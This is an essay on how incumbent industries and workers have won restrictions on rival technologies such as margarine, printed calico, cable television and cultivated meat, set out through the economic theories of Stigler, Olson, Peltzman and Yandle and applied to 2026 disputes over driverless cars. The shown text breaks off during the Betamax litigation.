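# Threatened industries and restrictions on the use of AI

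## How can an industry get a rival technology restricted?

In the spring of 2026, the governor of Massachusetts dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless ride services such as Waymo's, after labour leaders objected in a meeting with the state's economic development secretary. In *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, Wilkins (2026) attributes the decision to groups including the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers in the state.

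The drivers are an incumbent, meaning a firm, profession or organised workforce that already supplies what a new technology would supply. For them, the driverless car is a substitute technology, meaning one that can replace an existing product or kind of work. A navigation app is not a substitute because it only assists drivers. By keeping the provision out of the bill, the drivers preserved a deployment restriction, which is a rule on who may use an AI system, where and for what, rather than on how developers build it.

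Conflicts of this kind began centuries before AI. Farmers, railways, doctors and elevator operators have all sought rules to hold back a competitor, and since the 1960s economists have developed a general theory of when such groups succeed. Incumbents also find allies. In September 2026, Uber sided with a union to slow driverless cars. *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026) attributes the move to competition from Waymo rather than concern for employees. An incumbent coalition is a group of incumbents who press together for the same restriction on a rival technology, along with any allies from outside the industry.

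### The instruments

Most of the available instruments fall short of prohibition.

- A ban forbids the technology or some use of it. Building trade unions have turned building codes against materials that save labour, an example that the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, gave in 1971.
- A tax makes the new product dearer, as the federal tax on margarine did from 1886.
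- A labelling or colouring rule makes it look different from the old one; many US states once forbade yellow margarine.
- A licence requirement reserves the work for people who hold a state licence. A bill in the District of Columbia would let the city's regulator demand a driver's licence from anyone who operates a driverless car remotely, according to Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*.
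- A human-presence rule obliges a person to drive, supervise, approve or perform work that a machine could do. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites a Minnesota law of 1901 under which elevators in cities of more than 50,000 people had to have a licensed attendant.
- Liability makes the owner or maker pay for harm. In 1880 a man who had fallen down an elevator shaft asked a New York court to treat the elevator as a nuisance in itself, and the court refused.
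- A contract clause needs no legislature. A port employer may simply promise its dockworkers' union not to install cranes that run without an operator.

A mild restriction can be nearly as effective as a ban. If a rule requires driverless taxis to carry a paid attendant, for example, the taxis save no wages, so operators may have no reason to buy them even though they remain legal.

Stigler argued that an industry may prefer limits on its competitors to a cash subsidy, because it would have to share the subsidy with every new firm that entered the business to collect it. His example was the quotas that limited American oil imports when he wrote. They cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, while a cash payment of $2.5 billion would have suited the industry equally well. He proposed as a general hypothesis that every industry or occupation with enough political power will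 try to control entry.

### Why small groups organise and large ones do not

An industry with a motive to restrict a rival technology may still fail to campaign for it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the American economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to pursue it. He defined a collective good as one that cannot feasibly be withheld from other members of a group once one member has it. A tariff is a collective good for the industry it protects, and so is a ban on a rival product. Each member benefits whether or not they helped to win it, so a self-interested member of a large group will leave the work to others. Olson pointed out that no major modern state has managed to support itself through voluntary contributions, even though states can appeal to patriotism.

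Small groups overcome this difficulty more often, because each member's share of the benefit may be large enough to make contributing worthwhile even if others don't. Olson used counts by the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider to show how small the organised groups were. Of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Among consumers, a much larger group, about one in 160,000 had joined the National Consumers' League.

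Suppose that 1,000 producers would each lose $50,000 a year to a new product, and that banning it would cost each of 10 million consumers $8 a year. The ban would save the producers $50 million a year and cost the consumers $80 million, a net loss of $30 million. Yet only the producers have reason to lobby. Someone with $50,000 at stake will read the bill and call a legislator, while a consumer would spend more than $8 worth of time just learning that the bill existed. Economists say that such a rule has concentrated benefits and diffuse costs.

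The producers still face a free-rider problem. Suppose the campaign costs $5 million, or $5,000 from each of them, and its chance of success rises in proportion to the money raised. All 1,000 would be better off if they all paid. But one producer's $5,000 raises the chance of a ban by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth $50 a year to that producer, and a ban would protect the firms that gave nothing as fully as the firms that gave. The problem would disappear if a single company held a fifth of the industry, since it would have $10 million a year at stake and could sensibly pay for the whole campaign alone. But a thousand equal producers are already a large group in Olson's sense, and having more to lose than consumers do will not by itself lead them to form a lobby.

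Olson argued that a lobby usually grows out of an organisation that exists for some other purpose. A union bargains over wages and, where the law or the employer allows it, can make membership a condition of the job. Many state legislatures have required every practising lawyer to belong to the state bar association. The American Medical Association relied less on compulsion than on services that doctors could hardly do without, such as technical journals and help in malpractice suits; one doctor expelled from his medical society also lost his malpractice insurance. Such bodies already collect dues, so they can lobby without asking each member to volunteer, and Olson called their political power a by-product of their other work. College professors got their scholarly journals from separate learned societies, and their professional association offered little that they could not get elsewhere.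 It never gained anything like the doctors' influence.

Stigler remarked in 1971 that nobody had tested the by-product theory empirically. The Massachusetts case is consistent with it. Tens of thousands of app drivers are a large, scattered group of the kind Olson expected to stay silent, and they prevailed once they had a union, which Wilkins describes as the first of its kind in the country. One case cannot show that the union made the difference, but it suggests that when asking who will resist AI, it helps to look at which groups are organised as well as which stand to lose.

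### What politicians get out of it

Stigler's theory also explains why politicians supply the rule. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" rather than to protect the public. Parties need votes and money, and an industry can offer both. Voters choose representatives rarely and on all issues at once, so they have little reason to study any single measure. A legislator who turns down ten industries makes ten determined enemies, and gets too little support in return from people who were mildly against an oil quota or an unnecessary shipyard to stay in office. Later writers call the result regulatory capture, in which a regulator or a law comes to serve an interest group instead of the public, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's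 article never uses the phrase.

Stigler's best evidence concerns trucks, a substitute technology that was taking freight from the railways by the early 1930s. Every American state by then limited their size and weight. In Texas and Louisiana a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Stigler compared weight limits across the states and found that they were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where rail journeys were longer (trucks competed poorly over long distances) and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks, for which the effect of road quality was too weak to distinguish from chance. The pattern is what one would expect if railways and farmers had fought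 over the limits, though a correlation cannot show who lobbied whom. The limits may also have had a legitimate public purpose, since heavy trucks damage poor roads.

Stigler found a similar pattern in occupational licensing, which reserves certain work for people who hold a state licence. Doing such work without a licence, known as unauthorised practice, is an offence in many places, so licensing keeps competitors out very effectively. Members of the licensed professions were less likely to work for businesses, which would have had reason to oppose a rule that raised salaries. Veterinarians, whose customers were an identifiable group of livestock farmers, obtained licensing later in the states with the most livestock. Stigler admitted that his statistics on the timing of licensing within each occupation were not robust, and more than half of the coefficients were insignificant. The comparison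 is still relevant to AI, because doctors and lawyers mostly serve a scattered, unorganised public.

Incumbents do not get everything they ask for, as they would if Stigler were simply right. An essay in ProMarket on the fiftieth anniversary of his article lists overclaiming as its first weakness and gives the sentence about regulation and industry benefit as the main example. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, supplied the main correction in 1976 by adding that politicians also weigh the votes of the losers. In his model, a politician's support rises with the industry's profit and falls with the price consumers pay. At the price that would maximise profit, a small reduction costs producers almost nothing, because profit is flat at its peak, while every buyer gains from it. A politician who wants votes will therefore stop short of what the incumbents would choose. This can explain partial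 restrictions such as the District of Columbia bill, which would cap each operator's fleet of driverless cars at 200 rather than ban them, and would give ride-hailing drivers the right to organise. The theory also implies that protection should become harder to sustain as the new technology improves, because consumers lose more from the restriction. If the ban in the invented example cost each consumer $800 a year instead of $8, many of them would notice.

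### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler and Peltzman say little about why the public arguments for a rule matter if interests decide the outcome. Bruce Yandle addressed this question in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, when he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. The title refers to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on principle, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day each week without legal competition.

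In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle wrote that the Baptists provide the moral case, which lets a politician support the measure in public, while the bootleggers spend part of their expected profits on the politics. He held that neither contribution is enough alone. The Baptists also monitor enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to.

Yandle stressed that the interested party cares more about the details of a rule than its purpose. Bootleggers wanted limits on Sunday sales by legal outlets, but a limit on Sunday drinking would have lost them customers. His main modern example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required expensive scrubbers at every new coal-fired power station, whether or not it burned dirty coal. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states welcomed the rule, as did most environmental groups. A performance standard, which sets a result but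 not the method, would have let power stations meet the target by burning cleaner western coal. Yandle's theory suggests asking who already uses a method when a rule requires it and makes newcomers bear most of the cost.

The Baptists and the bootleggers don't have to conspire. The Baptists can campaign without knowing that the bootleggers exist, and the bootleggers don't even have to vote. The R Street Institute, a think tank that accuses AI developers of seeking regulation for profit, accepts that such alliances "need not be cynical", because people in an industry may share the advocates' worries. Sometimes one group has both motives. Dickinson cites a 1902 newspaper report on an elevator operators' union in St Paul, Minnesota, which had signed up 90 per cent of the city's elevator men and planned to stop anyone without a licence from running an elevator. The members expected to benefit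 and believed that the public would too.

The operators may have been right about public safety. Early elevators did kill people, and whether a trained attendant made them safer has to be judged from accident records, regardless of the operators' interest in their wages. Suppose the new product in the invented example also causes $40 million worth of injuries to bystanders each year. The ban now prevents $90 million of losses at a cost of $80 million, so it is worth having, even though the producers who lobby for it still have $50,000 each at stake and may never have thought about the bystanders.

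A rule can also do real good and still favour established firms, as Peltzman later stressed. The blog Conversable Economist (2022) summarises his examples: large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the American banking reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, led many small banks to close. Evidence about money, membership and lobbying can help show who gains from a rule, but judging whether the rule is justified requires evidence about crashes, misdiagnoses or bad legal advice, and about what people lose when they cannot use the machine.

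## Which threatened industries won bans or taxes, and what ended them?

American dairy farmers won their first laws against margarine in 1877, and the last state taxes on it expired in 1975. Over that period, they obtained bans, taxes, licence fees, colour rules and labelling rules, many of which judges or voters overturned. These restrictions are documented well enough to trace how they began, how they affected the trade and why they ended.

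### Margarine: from labels to prohibition

The French chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès developed margarine from beef tallow and milk in 1867, hoping to win a prize offered by Napoleon III. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Minnesota's Margarine Battles, 1885–1975* dates serious American production to a few years after his US patent of 1873. Margarine cost less than butter and looked much like it because manufacturers coloured it yellow.

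At first some farmers asked only that margarine not be sold as butter. Eastburn Reeder, a butter maker on the Pennsylvania Board of Agriculture, made this demand in 1877, but he considered margarine a legitimate business and wrote that its manufacturers should get a higher price for it if they ever surpassed butter. Dewees (1939), in *State and Federal Legislation and Decisions Relating to Oleomargarine*, a survey for the US Department of Agriculture, found that New York and Pennsylvania passed the first laws against this deception in 1877. The laws had little effect because the states lacked the staff to enforce them. New York created the office of dairy commissioner in 1884 to handle enforcement.

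By then dairymen wanted more than honest labels on margarine. They had formed a National Association for the Prevention of Adulteration of Butter in 1882, according to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Bitter Battle Over Bogus Butter*. By May 1886, 24 states had margarine laws, seven of which aimed to exclude the product altogether.

That August, Congress taxed margarine at 2 cents a pound, or 15 cents if imported, and charged manufacturers $600 a year, wholesalers $480 and retailers $48. Manufacturers also had to pack margarine in new wooden tubs holding at least ten pounds, each with a printed notice and a tax stamp (Lee 2015, *I Can't Believe It's Not Oleomargarine*). The annual fee could cost a small shop more than the tax. A grocer who sold 480 pounds a year paid the equivalent of 10 cents a pound in fees.

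Opponents of the margarine tax bill told President Grover Cleveland that it was meant to destroy one industry for the benefit of another, and that raising revenue was a pretense. When he signed it, Cleveland wrote that he would probably have vetoed it had he been sure of this. But he thought the taxes were too small to destroy an honest trade, and that if margarine could survive only by deceit, it deserved to fail. He added that no industry had a better claim to the law's incidental benefits than dairy farming. In a resolution sent to the Senate, a Pittsburgh workers' trades assembly complained that the tax would raise the price of a wholesome food and destroy jobs merely because margarine competed with butter.

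### How far the arguments about fraud and health were true

Fraud was a real problem in the 1880s. In testimony that the Macon Weekly Telegraph and Messenger printed in 1884, a grocer named J. D. Quinlan admitted giving margarine to anyone, including children, who asked for thirty-cent butter. He paid about 14 cents a pound for it and had sold it as butter for 28. He sold it as oleomargarine only to customers who asked for it by that name. The stamps and inspectors in the 1886 act offered customers like Quinlan's some of the protection they needed, but the tax did not help them know what they were buying.

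From 1902 Congress taxed yellow margarine at forty times the rate for white, which gave dealers a new reason to cheat, since they could avoid the higher tax by secretly colouring white margarine. The Bureau of Internal Revenue reported almost 2,000 violations in 1911 and asked for a single rate, which it said would raise more money and prevent a great deal of fraud, but Congress kept the two rates.

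In 1926 the Wisconsin Supreme Court found that nobody in the state had sold margarine as butter for many years. This fraud had not ended everywhere, and federal tax officials uncovered extensive violations again in 1935. But supporters of the state margarine taxes passed after 1929 no longer relied on fraud as their argument. Dewees reports that they openly said they wanted to protect the dairy industry.

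The Senate Finance Committee's *Issues of Oleomargarine Tax Repeal* (1948) covers the final stage of the debate over the margarine tax. Senator J. William Fulbright of Arkansas, a cotton state, testified that federal inspectors had seized butter 2,292 times between 1930 and 1947 and margarine 21 times. Americans ate far more butter than margarine, but not a hundred times more, so consumption alone does not explain the gap. However, the figures covered every kind of food-law violation, so they do not measure how often restaurants passed off margarine as butter. The dairy side also had a fair point that federal food inspectors had no power over margarine made and sold within one state.

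The health argument was weaker. After a long and costly investigation into the charge that margarine was "filthy grease", New York officials found no persuasive evidence of harm, according to New York Almanack's *Crimes Against Butter* (2022). In 1932 the Federal Trade Commission ordered two organisations to stop publishing claims that margarine was foul or unfit to eat. Butter did have one nutritional advantage in its natural vitamin A, which vegetable oils lack, but by 1948 manufacturers were adding the vitamin to 99 per cent of margarine.

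Anton Carlson, a physiologist at the University of Chicago, compared children whose only table fat was fortified margarine with children who ate butter, and found that both groups grew normally. Hugo Sommer, a professor of dairy industry at the University of Wisconsin, objected that the records covered only 6 to 24 months, a small part of childhood, and included too little about the rest of the diet. His criticism weakens the study, but it is not evidence that margarine stunted anyone. Trans fats, which later turned many people against margarine, cannot justify the law passed against it in 1886. Margarine was then made from tallow, and the trans fats came from a method of hardening vegetable oil that manufacturers adopted in the twentieth century.

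### What the courts allowed

The Supreme Court largely determined which state restrictions survived. *Plumley v. Massachusetts* (1894) concerned a Chicago manufacturer's Boston agent, who was convicted of selling a ten-pound package of margarine coloured to look like butter. He had labelled it correctly and complied with the federal tax law. Justice Harlan, writing for the Court, upheld the conviction. He reasoned that the colouring served only to deceive buyers who did not read labels closely, and that Massachusetts let anyone sell uncoloured margarine. Butter makers, however, could still colour their pale winter butter to look like the richer butter of June.

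New Hampshire went further and required margarine to be pink. Vermont, Minnesota, West Virginia and South Dakota passed similar laws, and in Minnesota sales stopped almost completely. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the New Hampshire law in *Collins v. New Hampshire* (1898). Justice Peckham reasoned that the law was in effect a prohibition, because it forced sellers to adulterate margarine with an unnatural colour until nobody would buy it. He wrote that if a legislature could require pink, it could also require blue, or an additive with an offensive smell. In *Schollenberger v. Pennsylvania*, decided the same day, the Court held that a state could not keep out margarine that arrived from another state and remained in its original package.

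A state could thus forbid yellow margarine but could not exclude margarine altogether or make it repulsive. More than half the states had laws against yellow margarine by 1902, and 32 had them in 1939.

Congress had more freedom because it used its power to tax. In *McCray v. United States* (1904), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to examine the motive behind the federal margarine tax, even if the tax was heavy enough to destroy the business. Manufacturers looked for gaps in the wording. The higher rate applied to "artificial coloration", so one Chicago firm put an ounce and a half of naturally reddish-yellow palm oil into a ten-pound package and paid the lower rate. The Court rejected this in *Cliff v. United States* (1904) because the oil did almost nothing except add colour. Manufacturers later found other yellow oils that they could use in quantity as genuine ingredients, and Congress did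 not close that gap until 1931.

### What the restrictions did to price and consumption

The 1902 law set the tax at 10 cents a pound for yellow margarine and a quarter of a cent for white. It also cut the annual fee for shops that sold only white margarine from $48 to $6. In Minneapolis and St Paul in 1916, high-grade margarine cost 26 cents a pound and high-grade butter 40 cents. If that margarine was white, a yellow version would have cost about 36 cents with the full tax passed on, removing most of margarine's price advantage over butter.

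Manufacturers instead sold white margarine with a packet of colouring, which customers kneaded in by hand. Federal rules let families do this at home, but a hospital that coloured margarine for its patients had to pay the $600 manufacturer's fee, as the American Hospital Association complained in 1948.

*Butter and Margarine Availability Over the Last Century* (Bentley and Ash, 2016) reports that the supply in the first half of the twentieth century averaged 16 pounds of butter and 2.8 pounds of margarine per person a year. These averages cannot show how much of the gap was due to the law, because many people preferred butter anyway. The state taxes of 1929 to 1935 allow a better test because they applied to white margarine too and differed from state to state. Dewees counted the shops licensed to sell white margarine before and after the taxes.

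| State tax on white margarine | Change in licensed shops, 1927–28 to 1936–37 |
|---|---|
| 5 cents a pound | down by about half |
| 10 cents a pound | down 91 per cent |
| 15 cents a pound | down 99.8 per cent |
| None | up 11 per cent |

In Washington and Wisconsin, the two states with the 15-cent tax, the number of shops licensed to sell margarine fell from 8,993 to 14. These figures count licences, not sales, and the Depression had cut the price of butter, which would have hurt margarine even without the tax. But the number of licensed shops grew in the untaxed states, which also went through the Depression. The high taxes worked as bans and raised very little money.

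Voters often rejected these measures in referendums. Between 1924 and 1936, voters in Oregon, Washington, California and Colorado overturned margarine taxes or rules that would have made margarine nearly impossible to produce. Oklahoma's voters kept their tax. The pattern fits the theory of concentrated benefits and diffuse costs, since consumers in a referendum vote on margarine alone.

### Why the restrictions ended

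Some restrictions on margarine helped create the farm lobby that later opposed them. In 1933 imported coconut oil supplied 75 per cent of the fat in American margarine. Fourteen states, many of them cotton-growing, then taxed margarine made with foreign oils, and Congress taxed coconut oil. Manufacturers switched to cottonseed and soybean oil, and by 1937 domestic vegetable oils made up almost 65 per cent of the total. This gave American crop farmers a direct interest in increasing margarine sales.

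By 1947 margarine took 32 per cent of cottonseed oil, more than any other use. The National Cotton Council, which represented growers and processors in 18 states, told the Senate that the margarine tax penalised one group of American farmers to help another. The American Soybean Association also testified, as did unions, grocers, hospitals and women's organisations that opposed the tax. Dairy groups warned that repeal would shrink herds and raise the price of milk. But dairy farmers had come to depend less on butter, because fresh milk paid better. A union witness said butter provided 1.36 per cent of Wisconsin dairymen's cash income in 1946.

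In 1948 farmers were almost evenly split on repealing the federal margarine taxes, with 39 per cent for and 37 per cent against, according to Gallup's *Americans Favored Margarine Tax Repeal*. By January 1949, 54 per cent favoured repeal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Tax Reform with a Side of Margarine* explains that Midwestern members, whose constituents included soybean growers as well as dairy farmers, no longer opposed margarine as a bloc. Congress repealed the taxes in March 1950.

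It kept a narrower rule against deception. Shops had to sell margarine in clearly marked wrapping, and restaurants that served yellow margarine had to identify it or cut it into triangles, as Time's *Butter Fingers* reported. These requirements addressed the fraud that had troubled Cleveland, at a small fraction of the cost to buyers.

Sixteen states still banned yellow margarine in 1950. Wisconsin was the last to repeal its colour ban, in 1967, after residents had smuggled margarine home from Iowa for years. Minnesota legalised yellow margarine in 1963 with the support of the state Farm Bureau, whose members included soybean growers, according to The Columbian's *Why Minn. once required margarine to be pink*. Minnesota and North Dakota kept taxing margarine until 1 July 1975.

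The new farm lobby was probably not the only cause of repeal. Wartime rationing had accustomed people to margarine, and in 1946 it cost 23 cents a pound while butter cost 71, so the restrictions cost consumers far more than they once had. Peltzman's theory would predict repeal under those conditions. But consumers had been paying for the tax since 1886 without getting it repealed, and the biggest change in Congress was that farm states no longer voted together. Margarine overtook butter in 1958, though butter had been losing ground since the war and would probably have lost more even without repeal.

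### The English Calico Acts

English wool and silk producers won similar protection more than a century before margarine existed. The East India Company was importing calicoes, printed Indian cottons that were light, washable and cheap. An act of 1700 banned wearing or using printed calicoes from Asia. But importers could still bring in plain cloth, and English workshops learned to print it, so the ban created a new domestic competitor for the wool and silk producers.

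In 1719 silk weavers from Spitalfields in London rioted and tore calico dresses off women in the street. Parliament responded in 1721 with an act that banned the use of most printed cottons, wherever they were printed, in clothing and home furnishings. The act's full title gave its purpose as preserving the wool and silk trades and employing the poor. Because Parliament openly accepted protecting jobs as a purpose of law, the weavers, unlike the dairy farmers, hardly needed any other argument for a ban.

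Exemptions weakened the ban. It did not cover cloth dyed entirely blue, and an act of 1736 confirmed that printers could use British cloth that mixed linen and cotton. The ban ended in 1774, when Richard Arkwright, whose spinning machines made strong all-cotton cloth possible, persuaded Parliament to legalise British printed cotton. As with margarine, domestic producers had come to profit from the banned product. The acts may even have helped them by keeping out finished Indian cloth while Lancashire manufacturers learned to compete.

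### Limits on cable television

American broadcasters won protection against cable television from a regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Early cable systems carried local stations to homes with poor reception, which suited the stations. In the 1960s cable companies began to bring in channels from distant cities, and local broadcasters feared losing viewers and advertising.

In 1966 the FCC barred cable systems in the 100 largest television markets from importing distant stations unless they could show at a hearing that this served the public. The commission argued that cable might ruin local stations, especially new and weak ones, and leave people who could not afford cable with worse television. This was plausible, because a station that loses advertising may cut its local news. But the FCC was acting on a prediction, and the rule left little chance to test it in the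 big cities while it was in force.

Cinema owners also feared pay television. They helped to put a ban on the California ballot, and voters approved it in 1964, so direct votes do not always favour the newcomer. The state's Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1966. At the federal level, the FCC limited the films and sports that paid cable channels could show, until an appeals court overturned those limits in 1977 for lack of evidence that free television needed them. The FCC relaxed its rules on distant stations in 1972 and repealed most of the remaining ones in 1980, after its economists found that cable did little harm to broadcasters. The cable restrictions lasted about 14 years, far less than the margarine laws, and the FCC's own research helped to end them.

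### Railway full-crew laws

A full-crew law sets the minimum number of workers on a train. It is the closest precedent for a rule requiring people to be present on machines that can run with fewer. Railway unions pressed for such laws in the early twentieth century, publicly citing safety. In 1907, Arkansas required six people on its longer freight trains: an engineer, a fireman to tend the boiler, a conductor and three brakemen.

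The safety argument was sound in the age of steam, when brakemen stopped trains by climbing along the roofs and turning a wheel on each car. Air brakes removed much of that work, and diesel engines, which spread in the 1940s and 1950s, had no boiler fire to tend. State laws and union contracts preserved the jobs. Railways called this featherbedding, which means paying for unnecessary work. The unions replied that a second person in the cab could watch for signals and take over if the engineer fell ill.

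The railways repeatedly failed to defeat the Arkansas laws in court. In 1967 a lower court found that the extra workers added nothing substantial to safety, but the US Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1968 and held that the legislature should weigh the evidence. The railways did better elsewhere. A federal arbitration board let them phase out most firemen's jobs on diesel freight trains from 1963, and many states repealed their laws. In 1981 Congress overrode crew requirements in the Northeast, where it was trying to rescue a failing rail network.

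The argument has since resumed over smaller crews. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration required two people on most trains. When it first proposed such a rule in 2016, it acknowledged having no conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. Few railways have tried to run without a second person, so the lack of statistics doesn't show that the second person is useless. But a crew rule can remain for decades without anyone knowing what it achieves, whereas a performance standard would require accident rates from the start.

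### Bans on cultivated meat

Producers grow cultivated meat from animal cells in tanks instead of raising and slaughtering animals. In June 2023, US regulators cleared the first two companies to sell it, and only a few restaurants had served it when the bans began. Italy passed the first national ban late that year, after the farmers' association Coldiretti campaigned for one by appealing to health and culinary tradition. Florida and Alabama banned it in 2024, and Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, Indiana and Texas did so in 2025.

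Supporters of the bans on cultivated meat in the United States gave two reasons: they doubted the new food's safety and wanted to protect ranchers. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida spoke openly of protecting the state's beef producers. Nebraska's governor, Jim Pillen, owns a large pork business. The meat industry did not unite behind the bans. Ranchers had more to fear than meatpackers, who could sell either conventional or cultivated meat. The Meat Institute, which represents meatpackers, opposed Florida's bill, and some large meat companies had invested in cultivated meat.

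The safety argument is hard to assess from experience because so few people have eaten the product. Federal regulators reviewed the two companies' chicken before allowing its sale and raised no safety objection. A state that distrusted that review could have required further tests or clear labels. A complete ban keeps people in the state from gaining experience with the product as food, much as the cable rules did with cable television in large cities.

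Indiana's ban runs until the end of June 2027 and the Texas ban until September 2027. The other five bans have no end date. Upside Foods, one of the two companies that won federal clearance, sued Florida in 2024. A federal judge rejected its argument that federal food law overrides the ban, but in April 2025 he allowed the company to argue that Florida was unlawfully discriminating against products from other states.

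That claim resembles the margarine cases, but the law has changed since 1898. The Supreme Court no longer gives special protection to goods in their original package, and in 2023 it upheld a California rule on pork that applied equally to producers inside and outside the state. Florida's ban also applies to everyone, so a challenger has to show that it still favours local ranchers over outside competitors.

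### The Red Flag Act, a disputed case

Popular histories often count Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 among the restrictions won by threatened industries. It limited steam vehicles on roads to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required a crew of three, one of whom walked at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. According to the usual account, railway and stagecoach owners used the act to cripple the motor car.

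There is some evidence of such motives a generation earlier. In 1831 a parliamentary committee heard that a steam carriage would pay 48 shillings in tolls on one road near Liverpool where a loaded stagecoach paid 4. The committee judged steam carriages safe and recommended lower tolls. Horse owners had influence over the trusts that ran the toll roads, and many members of Parliament later had railway investments.

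The story fits the 1865 act less well, because railways had by then taken most of the long-distance coach trade and coach owners had little left to protect. Practical motor cars did not yet exist. The act dealt mainly with traction engines, slow machines weighing many tons that hauled heavy loads and drove farm machinery, and these were poor competitors for trains. Their iron wheels damaged roads that local people paid to repair, and their noise and steam frightened horses. To address that danger, the act required the man with the flag to warn riders and help horses past.

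Railway directors and coach owners had an interest in the outcome, but that does not prove they influenced the act. Votes by the directors or petitions from the coach owners would be better evidence, and without them road damage and safety explain the text of the act at least as well. Parliament dropped the compulsory flag in 1878 but still required someone to walk ahead of the vehicle. This rule made sense for traction engines, but it also held back light motor cars when they appeared, whether or not any incumbent intended this. Early motorists and manufacturers campaigned against it, and in 1896 Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons.

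### What the cases share

These cases are a selected sample because they are famous successes. Writers remember the pink margarine law because it was absurd and it passed, while bills that died in committee leave little trace. Critics of regulation add more examples to support their argument. Atkinson (2009), in *Innovation and Its Army of Opponents*, cites laws in all 50 states that stopped car makers from selling directly to customers, and rules from the 1970s that made supermarkets put a price label on every item after barcodes had arrived. Dickinson describes a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation running from the printing press to ChatGPT. Such examples show that incumbents can win, but without a count of failed attempts they cannot show how often.

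These cases are more useful for showing how restrictions end. Consumers seldom won repeal on their own. Restrictions on printed cotton, margarine and the motor car ended after domestic producers had acquired a stake in these products, while court rulings and the regulator's own research helped cable. Cultivated meat has few producers so far, and no large group of farmers depends on selling to them. The safety or fraud argument for a restriction usually had some truth at first, but the restriction often outlasted the conditions that had made the argument true.

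| Case | Who pressed for it | Public reason | Instrument | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margarine, US | Dairy farmers | Fraud, health | Taxes, fees, bans, colour rules | 1877–1975; federal taxes 1886–1950 | Cotton and soybean growers, high butter prices, court rulings |
| Printed calico, England | Wool and silk producers | Jobs for the poor | Ban on wearing and use | 1701–1774 | British cotton manufacturers |
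| Cable television, US | Broadcasters, cinema owners | Free local television | Limits on channels and programmes | Mainly 1966–1980 | Court ruling, the FCC's own research |
| Full train crews, US | Railway unions | Safety | Human-presence rule | From the early 1900s; new federal rule in 2024 | State repeals, arbitration, federal override in the Northeast |
| Cultivated meat, Italy and seven US states | Farm groups, sympathetic governors | Safety, tradition, protection of ranchers | Ban on sale | Since 2023 | Not ended; two state bans expire in 2027 |
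| Steam road vehicles, Britain | Disputed | Safety, road damage | Speed limits, human-presence rule | 1865–1896 for light vehicles | Motorists and car makers |

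## Why do some attempts to block a technology fail?

In 1721 the British Parliament banned most printed cotton to protect wool and silk weavers. In 1812 it rejected a bill to protect stocking knitters and made breaking knitting frames a capital crime. Both groups had petitioned and rioted. Comparing failures like the knitters' with the successes helps to show what the unsuccessful groups lacked.

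### The Luddites

The knitters mostly worked at home in the English Midlands, on frames they rented from a master. The Victorian Web records that they smashed 300 frames in 1779, after a bill to regulate the trade failed. By 1810, wartime limits on trade and a change in fashion had reduced the value of their work. According to The National Archives, the Luddite attacks, named after the mythical leader Ned Ludd, began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire the next year.

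The Luddites did not all have the same complaint. The stocking frame was more than 200 years old, and the Nottingham knitters who used it objected mainly to low pay, untrained workers and shoddy stockings cut from wide pieces of cloth. Only the wool finishers of Yorkshire faced a technology that fully replaced their labor. They attacked machines that raised and sheared the surface of cloth, which was their job.

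Both groups also tried lawful means. The finishers had relied on old statutes against one of these machines, the gig mill, until Parliament repealed them in 1809. The knitters' leader, Gravenor Henson, lobbied for more than five months for a bill against fraud and abuses in their trade. The House of Lords rejected it in one afternoon (Luddite Bicentenary, *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords*, 2012). The Earl of Lauderdale argued that the law should not interfere in bargains between masters and workmen.

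Parliament was more divided over how to punish the machine-breakers. *The Frame Breaking Act* of 1812 applied to anyone who broke into a house or shop intending to destroy frames or the goods on them. In Hansard's *Frame Work Bill*, one member said he wished he could support the government, given the alarming state of Nottingham, but could not vote for the measure. Hansard also prints a formal protest by peers, who complained that the bill copied wording from an earlier act and added the death penalty, which the earlier act had never carried. The government sent troops to the affected areas and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

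The wool and silk weavers who rioted against calico in 1719 were fighting an import, and they had powerful allies in the landowners who raised sheep and wanted to sell wool. The Luddites were fighting British manufacturers. Few Luddites could vote, and the law forbade them to form unions. Their attacks led some Nottingham employers to raise pay rates for a time, but the Luddites obtained no law against the machines.

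### The film studios and the video recorder

The American film studios failed to block the home video recorder even though they had money and influence. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in the United States in 1975. Universal and Disney sued the following year, arguing that people who taped films from television infringed copyright and that Sony was responsible because it sold them the machine. Universal's parent company was developing a rival product, a videodisc that could play films but not record them.

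The studios lost at trial in 1979 and won on appeal in 1981. They also asked Congress to add a royalty to the price of video recorders and blank tapes. Their chief lobbyist, Jack Valenti, told a House committee in 1982 that the recorder was as dangerous to film producers as the Boston Strangler was to a woman alone at home.

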